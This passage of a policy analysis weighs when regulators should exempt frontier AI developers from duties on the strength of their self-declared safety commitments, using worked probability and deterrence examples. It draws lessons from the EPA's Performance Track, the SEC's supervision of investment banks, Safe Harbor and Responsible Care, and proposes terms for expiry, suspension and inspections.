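The odds that a developer will keep its commitments start at one to one. The ratio in brackets is about 1.06 for a signature, 2.8 for audit access and 8 for embedded evaluators. A condition doesn't help regulators distinguish keepers from breakers if most of both groups accept it.

The stricter conditions also deny relief to some developers that deserve it. Twenty keepers refuse the evaluators, perhaps because they fear for their trade secrets. A refusal is still informative, since only 20 of the 110 developers that refuse (18%) are keepers.

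A refusal to sign would lower the regulator's confidence from 50% to 33%, because 5 keepers and 10 breakers refuse. On these numbers, a refusal like Meta's would count against a company much more than a signature would count in its favour. But this result rests on a guess that breakers refuse twice as often as keepers, so a regulator should probably ask Meta for its reasons rather than rely on it.

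### Step 2: how much confidence is enough?

The answer depends on what relief saves and what it puts at risk. Suppose relief saves the developer $10 million a year in duplicated work, whether or not the developer keeps its promise. If the developer breaks its promise, relief also adds $50 million a year in expected harm (the possible damage multiplied by its probability), because the regulator has waived some of its checks and so notices the breach later.

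If the regulator is 89% confident that a developer will keep its commitments, there is an 11% chance that it has given relief to one that will break them. The expected harm is then about $5.6 million, which is less than the $10 million saved. At 74% confidence, the expected harm is about $13 million, so relief does more harm than good. The expected harm equals the saving at 80% confidence, so relief is worthwhile only above that level.

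> confidence needed = 1 − (saving from relief ÷ harm added if the promise fails)

Only embedded evaluators are enough on these figures, and that result depends on sincere developers also being competent. If a sincere developer's safeguards work only 85% of the time, the chance that the developer is sincere and its safeguards work is 89% of 85%, or 76%. Relief is then no longer justified, assuming a failed safeguard does as much extra harm as a broken promise. The safeguards would have to work more than 90% of the time for relief to be justified. A regulator could spend months investigating a company's motives when it would learn more by trying to break the company's safeguards.

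### Step 3: will the developer want to keep its promise?

Steps 1 and 2 treat keeping a promise as part of a company's character, but whether a company keeps a promise also depends on what it would lose by breaking it. Suppose a developer can gain $20 million by releasing a model in breach of its commitment. If the regulator finds out, it fines the developer $1 million, the maximum for one violation under SB 53, and withdraws relief for six years. The relief is worth $10 million a year, so losing it costs the developer $60 million.

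Detection therefore costs the developer $61 million. A developer that cares only about money will break the promise unless the chance of detection is above 20/61, or about 33%. Almost all of the deterrence comes from the threat to withdraw relief. With the fine alone, breaking the promise would be profitable even if detection were certain.

Suppose the regulator has a 50% chance of detecting a broken promise. The expected penalty is $30.5 million, so the developer keeps its promise. But if the relief waives the incident reports and inspections that reveal broken promises, the chance may fall to 20%. The expected penalty is then only $12.2 million, and the developer does better by breaking its promise and taking the $20 million.

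The regulator could make up for weaker detection by raising the fine above $40 million or withdrawing relief for ten years, but waiving some other duty and keeping the reports would usually be simpler. A developer could also give up the power to break its promise, for example by giving an outside body a veto over releases. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about how the United States might reassure rival states, calls such measures foreclosure guarantees.

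When detection is likely enough, a breaker that responds to financial incentives will behave like a keeper, so the regulator has much less need to tell them apart. If the regulator lets detection become unlikely, it has to rely entirely on the 89% from step 1.

### Harrington's model of enforcement

The economist Winston Harrington published a model in 1988 that relies on a similar threat. He wanted to explain why American companies obeyed pollution rules much of the time, even though the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursued violations and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of complying. *Regulatory Dealing* sets out this puzzle.

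*Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) describes Harrington's model, in which the agency divides companies into two groups. It inspects the target group more often and fines its members more heavily. A company in the lenient group moves to the target group if an inspector catches it breaking the rules, and it can return only after an inspector finds it complying.

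In a hypothetical example, the agency inspects companies in the lenient group one year in five, on average, and moves violators to the target group without fining them. It inspects the target group every second year, on average, and fines each violation $1 million. Complying costs a company $1 million a year. The expected fine in the target group is only $500,000 a year, so a company that looked just one year ahead would break the rules. But it would then stay in the target group forever. If it values each year's costs at 90% of the previous year's, those fines would cost it $5 million in today's money. Complying whenever it is in the target group, and breaking the rules whenever it is in the lenient group, would cost about $3.8 million.

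The company therefore complies while it is in the target group, to avoid being kept there, even though complying costs twice the expected fine. This is a very efficient use of a small fine, but on these numbers the company is in the target group, and so complies, only two years in seven. Friesen shows that this pattern holds in general for companies with middling compliance costs, which break the rules while the agency is lenient and obey them while it is strict.

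This result is uncomfortable for a regulator who plans to reward AI developers with lighter supervision. A river may recover if a factory pollutes it only in some years, but a single release of a dangerous model could be a catastrophe. Friesen also finds that having two groups gives the agency no advantage if it wants full compliance. A company that always complies has nothing to fear from extra inspections, so the threat of being moved to the target group can't be its reason for complying.

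Relief for AI developers can avoid this problem if it benefits even a developer that complies fully. In step 3, a developer that loses relief has to do $10 million of extra work every year, even if it behaves perfectly. A developer with relief therefore has something to lose from its first violation, but only if the regulator is still likely to detect it.

#### How well the model holds up

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates that if American regulators stopped treating repeat polluters more severely while fines stayed at the same level, the damage from pollution would rise by 164%. The figure depends on the paper's own model of how plants decide to invest, but it is large enough to suggest that escalation matters in practice.

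People may respond to it less neatly than Harrington assumed. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had laboratory participants move between two inspection groups and found that their behaviour changed less sharply than the model predicts. A developer might therefore keep its promise when the chance of detection is 30%, or break it at 40%, so a regulator shouldn't assume that aiming for 34% is safe.

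Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, objects that the model assumes identical companies whose compliance costs the agency knows, and that its results may not hold without these assumptions. This is a serious problem for AI, where developers differ greatly and only the company knows what a delay would cost it. *Regulatory Dealing* offers a different explanation of the original puzzle, in which the agency overlooks some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. An AI regulator might make similar bargains, but overlooking a missed biological test because a company filed its paperwork on time would be dangerous.

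Shimshack and Ward (2018) found, in data on American water pollution, that extra sanctions deterred ten times as many violations when regulators directed them at companies that rarely broke the rules. This was because threats against these companies took few resources to maintain, since regulators seldom had to carry them out, and not because the companies responded more strongly to threats. By this reasoning, regulators should keep threatening to sanction AI developers with good records.

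*Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford 2008) extends Harrington's model by giving companies that report their own violations more lenient enforcement later. In the extended model, companies look for accidental violations more often and repair more of the damage. Under reasonable conditions, however, some substitute this self-policing for obeying rules they break on purpose. A developer might similarly report minor faults in its chatbot so that the regulator pays less attention to its release decisions.

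### Which guesses matter most

The regulator can find the fine in the statute and can ask the developer for its spending on duplicated reports. It can roughly estimate its chance of detecting a broken promise from how past violations came to light, though nobody knows how many went undetected. Most of the other inputs are much harder to estimate.

The least certain estimate is the first, the share of developers that would keep the promise under pressure. There are few frontier developers, and hardly any known cases in which a finished model crossed a published threshold while a competitor was close behind. The calculation starts at 50% because the true share is unknown. The next table shows how the regulator's confidence changes if the share is higher or lower.

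| Share of keepers at the start | After a signature | With audit access | With embedded evaluators | With embedded evaluators, if safeguards work 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 41% | 67% | 57% |
| 50% | 51% | 74% | 89% | 76% |
| 80% | 81% | 92% | 97% | 82% |

A regulator who initially expects 20% of developers to keep their commitments can't reach the 80% threshold by any of these methods. One who initially expects 80% to keep them can reach it with a signed commitment if the safeguards always work, but only because he already trusted developers that much. With embedded evaluators and safeguards that work 85% of the time, granting an exemption is worthwhile only if more than two-thirds of developers keep their commitments to begin with.

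The regulator's own actions may also change the share. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyses a game in which a weak safety rule can leave a technology less safe than no rule, because the company that builds the general model cuts its own safety spending. Stronger rules can make the technology safer and also benefit the companies, since each can rely on the other to do its part. A regulator therefore can't assume that developers will be as careful after a rule change as they were before.

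The acceptance rates in step 1 are also guesses, and they depend on how strict the condition is in practice. The 89% figure assumes that only one breaker in ten would let evaluators in. If breakers can negotiate narrow terms, as OpenAI did for its first embedded assessments, perhaps four in ten would accept, and the regulator's confidence would fall to 67%. OpenAI may well be a keeper, but terms like these make it harder to tell. If the regulator's initial confidence is 50% and safeguards always work, relief stops being worthwhile once two breakers in ten accept.

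Harm is almost as difficult to estimate. If a broken promise adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of a disaster that costs $1 trillion, the expected harm is the $50 million in the example. At 1 in 1,000 it is $1 billion, and the regulator would need to be 99% confident before granting relief. No expert can reliably tell these two probabilities apart for a model that does not exist yet. But waiving a report that another authority already holds might add less than $10 million of expected harm even if the developer were certain to break its promise. That kind of relief is worth granting however little the regulator trusts the company.

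The answer in step 3 depends most on what the developer gains by breaking its word. An early release of a successful model could be worth much more than $20 million. If the gain exceeds $61 million, even the certainty of being caught isn't enough to deter the developer, and the regulator needs larger penalties or the power to stop the release.

### The objection of false precision

A critic could reasonably say that a calculation like this does more harm than good. An official who reads "89%" in a memo will tend to treat it as a measurement, although it came from three guesses. The method is also easy to abuse. In the version where safeguards work 85% of the time, a developer's economist could raise the starting share from 50% to 70%, which would raise the final figure from 76% to 81%. Relief would then appear worthwhile, and nobody could prove the economist wrong. Spence conceded that a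 numerical example like his own can illustrate a principle without proving that it holds generally.

A regulator who refuses to write down numbers still has to make the same judgements, and other people will find it harder to see where they disagree with him. The calculation is most useful when he works backwards to find what the developer must show. If embedded evaluators deter nine in ten developers who would otherwise break their commitments, the developer has to show that its safeguards work more than 90% of the time, and a team of skilled attackers can test that. If the developer wants fewer inspections, it has to explain how the regulator would still have at least a one in three chance of discovering a broken commitment. Both sides can bring evidence on these questions, whereas an argument about whether the company is trustworthy could go on indefinitely.

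This reply works less well for the starting share, because neither side has much evidence about it. The regulator should publish the result for several starting shares and be wary of any relief that is worth granting only if most developers are keepers.

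## Setting conditions and withdrawing relief: lessons from earlier programmes

Nobody knows what share of AI developers would keep an expensive promise, but regulators in other industries have for decades granted relief based on companies' own declarations. Three of these programmes left good records of what companies declared, what relief they received and who checked their declarations. All three ended badly, though one did far more damage than the others.

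### Performance Track

The EPA started Performance Track in 2000 to reward factories and other sites that did more than environmental law required. To join, a site needed a system for managing its effects on the environment, a reasonably clean legal record and some contact with its neighbours. It also set its own targets, usually four, for the next three years, covering areas such as water use or air emissions. In return, members could fly a Performance Track flag, and the EPA made them a low priority for routine inspections, let some of them store hazardous waste for two or three times the normal period, and accepted less frequent reports on air pollution.

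To join Performance Track, a site filled in a 29-page form, and a senior manager signed a statement that the site complied with the law. *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014) explains that officials checked the form and the enforcement databases but did not visit applicants. Over the life of the programme, officials made about 250 visits, covering fewer than a third of the sites they had admitted.

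The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007) examined a random sample of 40 members. Thirty had finished a three-year cycle, and only two of those had met all their targets. Among the other 28, the most common result was meeting half. The EPA replied that it had encouraged "stretch" goals, which members might well miss, and that meeting half of them was a significant success.

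This argument has some merit, since a site that aims to cut its water use by 20% and manages 12% has done more than one that aims for 5% and achieves it. But under the EPA's rules, missing a target was also no reason to remove a member, and an outsider could not easily tell an ambitious site from one that had stopped trying.

By January 2007 the EPA had asked 45 sites to leave the programme, 20 for not sending in reports and 25 for inadequate management systems. As of August 2006 it had not asked anyone to leave for breaking environmental law, although one member had faced 20 formal enforcement actions in five years.

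Most members did much better than that. Of the 35 sampled sites that inspectors had visited in the previous five years, 22 had no compliance problems, and 13 did worse than their industry's average on at least one measure. Inspectors had not visited the other five sites in the sample during that time, and two of those were chemical plants.

Critics exposed the weaker members partly with records that ordinary law still required. In January 2006 the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, wrote that 14 members appeared to have broken federal environmental laws at least six times in three years. It also pointed out that some were releasing more toxic pollution than before they joined. The inspector general's report followed in 2007, and stories by NBC and the Philadelphia Inquirer in 2008. If the EPA had also excused members from reporting their toxic releases, critics would have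 had to rely much more on members' own progress reports, which the EPA did not validate.

A new EPA administrator, Lisa Jackson, announced the end of the programme in March 2009, and by late June enforcement staff had instructions to stop all special treatment. Withdrawal was easy because members went back to the ordinary rules and gave up little. The EPA had estimated that its regulatory relief saved the average site about $1,350 a year. In 2006 the agency spent $2.2 million on grants and contracts to run the programme, or about $5,300 for each of its 417 members, in addition to the time of about 28 staff.

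Coglianese and Nash found no good evidence that members performed better than similar sites that had stayed out. Members differed in that they valued recognition and sought out officials and community groups. Some managers of non-member sites did good work but preferred not to talk about it. A regulator should therefore not take attendance at consultations alone as evidence that one AI developer is safer than another.

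### Investment banks under voluntary supervision

In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, offered to let the largest investment banks use their own risk models to calculate the capital in their brokerage firms, if the parent company agreed to let the SEC supervise the whole group. Brokers had to hold capital, meaning their own money, to absorb losses. The existing rules made them subtract a fixed percentage from the value of each type of asset when calculating their capital. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined the new programme, called Consolidated Supervised Entities. SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority* notes that joining also let their European operations avoid oversight by the EU.

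These banks were in effect declaring that their models measured their risks properly. The SEC had to approve the models before a bank could join, and it received regular reports afterwards. But Bear Stearns nearly ran out of cash in March 2008 and had to sell itself to JPMorgan Chase. By late September, Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and the other two had become bank holding companies supervised by the Federal Reserve.

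According to CBS News' *Will There be an SEC Next Year?*, the SEC's inspector general found that the agency had repeatedly missed warning signs at Bear Stearns. Staff knew the bank had borrowed heavily and held too many mortgage securities, but they did not make it change course. Bear Stearns was also meeting the SEC's capital requirements when it collapsed. An AI regulator could likewise see a developer pass every test in its framework and then have a kind of disaster the tests did not cover.

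The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme on 26 September 2008. In his *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work" and said that the banks' freedom to withdraw from supervision whenever they liked had weakened the programme. Hamilton (2008), in *SEC's Consolidated Supervised Entities Program Ended*, reports that Cox considered it "fundamentally flawed from the beginning" for that reason.

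Cox had reasons to prefer this explanation, since he had been asking Congress for more authority and it was more comfortable to blame the programme's design than his own agency's failure to act on what it knew. Still, he was right about withdrawal, and the problem was perhaps worse than he described. If the SEC had expelled a bank, it could no longer have monitored the parent company, which no other American agency supervised in the same way. The bank would also have lost benefits such as its lighter capital rules, but expulsion would have been a poor way to protect the public. The EPA never had this difficulty, because a factory that left Performance Track still had to obey the Clean Air Act.

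#### Did the programme raise leverage?

People still disagree about whether the programme let the banks borrow more. Lee Pickard, a former SEC official, argued in 2008 that it had, and journalists soon wrote that the SEC had abolished a limit of about $12 of debt for each dollar of capital. Shortly before its collapse, Bear Stearns had about $33 of assets for each dollar of shareholders' money, so if its assets had lost roughly 3% of their value, the shareholders' money would have been gone.

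Erik Sirri, who ran the SEC's trading and markets division, answered in 2009 that the agency had not removed any limit on leverage in 2004. The large brokers had long used a different capital test, and neither test applied to the parent companies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted that some of the banks were more leveraged in 1998 than in 2006.

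Sirri's side seems to have the stronger argument about the limit. But the SEC had expected the banks' models to reduce the brokers' capital deductions by around 40%, so the banks did gain room to take more risk. They also had a strong reason to believe their models, because a model that showed low risk let them do more business.

### Safe Harbor

European law restricted the transfer of personal data to countries that did not protect it adequately. From 2000, an American company could receive such data if it self-certified to the US Department of Commerce each year that it followed seven privacy principles. According to the department's *Safe Harbor Workbook*, the data could be anything from staff telephone lists to patient records for drug research. The FTC could take action if a company's declaration was false.

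*The US Safe Harbor* (2008), by the Australian consultancy Galexia, reviewed all 1,597 entries on the official list. It tested only the principle on enforcement, which required a company to give people a workable way to pursue complaints. Only 348 organisations passed. Some of the others sent complainants to an arbitration service that charged $350 to $800 an hour plus a $275 fee. These organisations either didn't mention the cost or expected the complainant to share it.

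Galexia doubted that many of the 348 would have met the other six principles, since some had privacy policies only two sentences long. It also found 206 organisations that falsely claimed on their websites to be members. Private certification companies had accredited 36 of these as current members, so a regulator that plans to rely on AI auditors should check the auditors' work.

The 22% pass rate makes the scheme look a little worse than it was, because the list included duplicates and companies whose certification had lapsed. But the researchers needed little more than the list and the companies' own websites, so the Department of Commerce could have done the same work at any time. It also had plenty of warning. The World Privacy Forum's *Commerce and International Privacy Activities* describes two earlier studies, from 2001 and 2004, both requested by the European Commission, which identified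 problems that were still there in 2008.

The FTC then obtained consent orders against six companies. According to Foley & Lardner's *FTC Obtains Consent Orders Against Companies Claiming to Be Safe Harbor Certified*, all six had let their certification lapse while still advertising it. These were probably the easiest cases to prove, because the FTC only had to compare each company's website with the list of certified companies. The FTC later acted against MySpace, Google and Facebook. Even so, Galexia told the European Parliament in 2013 that the level of false claims remained high. The European Commission estimated that about 10% of companies claiming to meet the standard did so falsely. IAPP's *The Plain Truth About Safe Harbor* connects this figure to the lack of any regulatory scrutiny when companies certified themselves.

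The EU's Court of Justice struck down the Safe Harbor arrangement in October 2015, after the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems complained about Facebook. It was mainly concerned that American intelligence agencies could access the data, which no company's declaration could have prevented. The court accepted that self-certification can be lawful, but said that its reliability depends on effective ways to detect and punish violations. All participating companies immediately lost their legal basis for transferring data, whether or not they had followed the arrangement's seven principles.

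### Do companies that volunteer behave better?

Failed programmes get more attention than successful ones, so a regulator should also look at statistical studies. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined Responsible Care, a code of conduct that the American chemical industry's trade association adopted after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984. Every member had to sign the code, but at that time the association required no outside verification and had no explicit penalties for companies that ignored it.

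The study compared the toxic emissions of members and other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Companies with dirtier plants for their size and industry were more likely to be members, and there was evidence that members then improved more slowly than non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used later data to compare statistically similar plants, and estimated that participation raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%.

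*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) reports a more encouraging result from an EPA policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. After companies reported themselves, regulators inspected them less often. These companies still improved their compliance and environmental performance compared with similar companies that had not reported, so the lighter treatment appears to have been justified.

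Short and Toffel's earlier study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), helps to explain when this works. It followed industrial sites under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Sites that promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

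The companies in these studies chose whether to join or report, so researchers can't fully separate a programme's effect from other causes, such as a new plant manager who cares about pollution. But differences in what the programmes required help reconcile the results. A company could sign the chemical industry's code without admitting anything, whereas one that used the EPA's policy had to tell officials about a specific violation and fix it, and the EPA kept its power to inspect and fine.

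For AI, this evidence supports some leniency towards developers that report their own failures, but much less towards those that have only signed a code. It also suggests that relief is a poor way to reform a developer with a bad record, or to reward a promise made under threat from officials.

### When self-declaration fails

A false declaration does harm when four conditions hold. The company gives up little by making the declaration and stands to gain by breaking it. Officials miss the breach, or notice it and leave the company in the programme anyway. The damage stays hidden until it is too late to correct the problem. The table shows whether these conditions held in each of the four cases.

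| Condition | Performance Track | SEC programme | Safe Harbor | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry is free or cheap | Mostly: a long form but no visit | No: the SEC had to approve the models | Yes | Mostly: it came with membership of the association |
| Checks fall after entry | Federal inspections fell, but state inspections mostly did not | No, but supervision was weak | Few checks at any stage | No required outside checks in the period studied |
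| The regulator cannot or does not expel members | It removed none for violations in the first years | Expulsion would have ended its view of the parent company | Little enforcement for most of the first decade | The association had no explicit penalties |
| Harm shows late | Sometimes | Yes | Often, since people rarely learn how companies use their data | Sometimes |
| The promise conflicts with profit | Somewhat | Strongly | Somewhat | Somewhat |

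Weak expulsion is the only condition that clearly applies to all four programmes. This suggests that a power to remove members has little effect unless officials are prepared to use it, but it doesn't prove that weak expulsion caused the failures, since successful programmes may rarely expel anyone either. Coglianese and Nash describe a similar problem in a workplace safety programme that served as a model for Performance Track. Auditors found in 2009 that 12% of the safety programme's sites, which the government presented as model workplaces, had at least one injury or illness rate above their industry's average.

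Ease of entry matters less than one might expect. The SEC programme was the hardest to enter and had by far the worst outcome. Screening applicants can keep out companies that were never serious, but it does little about a company that was sound in 2004 but had become reckless by 2007.

The amount of damage seems to have depended more on how much firms profited and how long problems took to appear. When a factory missed its water target, its meter showed the excess that year. The banks profited for several years from the risks that eventually ruined them, and those profits made it harder for officials to object.

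A frontier developer is more like the banks than the factory. Breaking a promise to hold back a model could be very profitable, and months might pass before anyone used the model to cause serious harm. A regulator can't do much about either condition, so it has to be stricter in how it admits, checks and removes developers, which it does control.

### Terms for relief in AI

The terms below are for a modest exemption, such as permission to skip duplicate reports. They assume that a law already imposes the duty the developer wants relief from. Without such a law, the regulator would be in the SEC's position.

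#### An expiry date

Relief should last at most one year, and end sooner if the developer releases a model that is clearly more capable than those the regulator considered. It should lapse unless the regulator renews it. Performance Track members had to reapply every three years, which would be far too long for AI.

An expiry date works only if other people know it has passed. Safe Harbor certificates expired every year, and some companies kept displaying expired ones. The regulator should therefore keep a public list of current exemptions, and the law should make an exemption valid only while it appears on that list, whatever certificate the developer holds.

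Renewals take staff time on both sides. A careful developer might also lose its relief because an official was ill or the office had a backlog, so the regulator could allow a single 60-day extension for such delays. Renewal could also become a formality after a few years, so the developer should have to provide new evidence each time, such as the results of a recent attempt by outsiders to get past its safeguards.

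#### Automatic suspension

Officials often find it awkward to remove a company they have publicly praised. The EPA called Performance Track its "flagship" programme, and every expulsion for a serious violation would have been embarrassing. Relief should therefore stop without anyone having to decide, if the developer:

- misses the deadline for reporting a serious incident;
- refuses an inspector or evaluator something that the terms entitle them to see;
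- releases a model that its own tests put above a published threshold, without the safeguards it promised;
- fails to repair a safeguard within 14 days after an outside tester gets past it.

A prompt report of the developer's own mistake should not be on this list, or developers would have a reason to keep quiet.

Automatic rules will sometimes suspend relief for a company that doesn't deserve it, for example because a report arrived a day late over a holiday. This is tolerable when the relief is modest. If the relief is worth $10 million a year, a mistaken 30-day suspension costs the developer about $800,000, which won't ruin it. A mistake is much less tolerable when the relief is from lawsuits, because the developer could face an enormous claim over an injury that happened during those 30 days. This is another reason to keep relief from lawsuits small.

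Suspending an exemption also can't recall a model once the developer has published its weights, because anyone who downloaded them still has a copy. The regulator should therefore never waive a safety test that has to take place before release, because the test would be of little use by the time the regulator withdrew the waiver.

#### Notice of changes and departures

A developer with an exemption should give the regulator 90 days' notice before it weakens its framework. The relief should end on the day the change takes effect, unless the regulator has agreed to continue it. The notice requirement would go well beyond SB 53, which requires no advance notice.

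A developer that wants to give up its exemption should give 90 days' notice and hand over its records for the whole period. The investment banks could leave the SEC's supervision programme whenever it became uncomfortable, which was when the SEC most needed to see their books.

This term could delay a sensible change. A developer may discover that one of its safeguards doesn't work and want to replace it immediately. The developer should be free to do so, but its relief should be suspended until the regulator has reviewed the replacement. Changes that clearly strengthen the framework would need no notice, although the developer and the regulator will sometimes disagree about which changes qualify. Like SB 53's fines, the term may also discourage ambitious commitments.

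#### Inspections that continue

Inspections should be the last requirement a regulator waives. Short and Toffel's results suggest that companies keep voluntary promises better under close surveillance, and the threat of withdrawing relief won't deter companies that have little chance of being caught. The regulator should inspect each exempt developer at least once a year, on a random date. During a visit, officials could ask for one model's complete test logs and compare them with what the developer has published about it.

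Suppose an inspection takes five specialists four weeks. Inspecting ten developers once a year would then take 200 person-weeks, or between four and five full-time staff. That is a small team for a government, but its members would need skills that developers pay very well for. Developers would also have to give up staff time and accept some risk that an inspector leaks a trade secret.

Toffel and Short's findings allow some flexibility. If a developer reliably reports its own minor faults, the regulator could check for those less often and spend the time on release decisions instead.

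#### A regulator able to act

The SEC had much of the information it needed to act at Bear Stearns. An AI regulator should therefore have to answer every serious warning from an inspector, evaluator or employee in writing within 30 days, and either act or record why it has not. This requirement is partly meant to make officials uncomfortable about refusing to act. They may then act too readily to protect themselves, so developers should have a quick right of appeal.

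The officials who recruit developers should not also decide whether to expel them. Performance Track staff encouraged likely candidates to apply, through phone calls, mailings and conference talks, and had an internal goal of increasing the number of applicants. Even honest staff in that position may give a doubtful member another year.

Legislators could fund this work by charging the developers that hold exemptions, but the regulator would then lose income each time it withdrew one. Charging every developer the law covers, with or without an exemption, would be safer. Ten developers paying $500,000 each would provide $5 million a year. Developers that receive no relief would object to paying for a scheme that helps their competitors, though the staff it funds could also enforce the ordinary rules.

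#### Fewer companies will apply

These terms would probably put some developers off. Coglianese and Nash found that voluntary programmes with stricter requirements and larger rewards tended to attract fewer members, because the extra rewards did not make up for the extra work. North Carolina's scheme had 97 sites in its easiest tier in 2011 and little more than a dozen in each of the two harder ones. Wisconsin's had 82 in its easier tier and six in its harder one.

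The pattern might be weaker among AI developers, which could save millions of dollars rather than $1,350. But a regulator shouldn't loosen the terms merely because few developers apply. A developer that doesn't apply still has to obey the law in full, so the public loses no protection, and the developer pays for some paperwork it could have avoided. If hardly any developers apply even for a generous exemption from duplicate reports, the duplication was perhaps less of a burden than they claimed.
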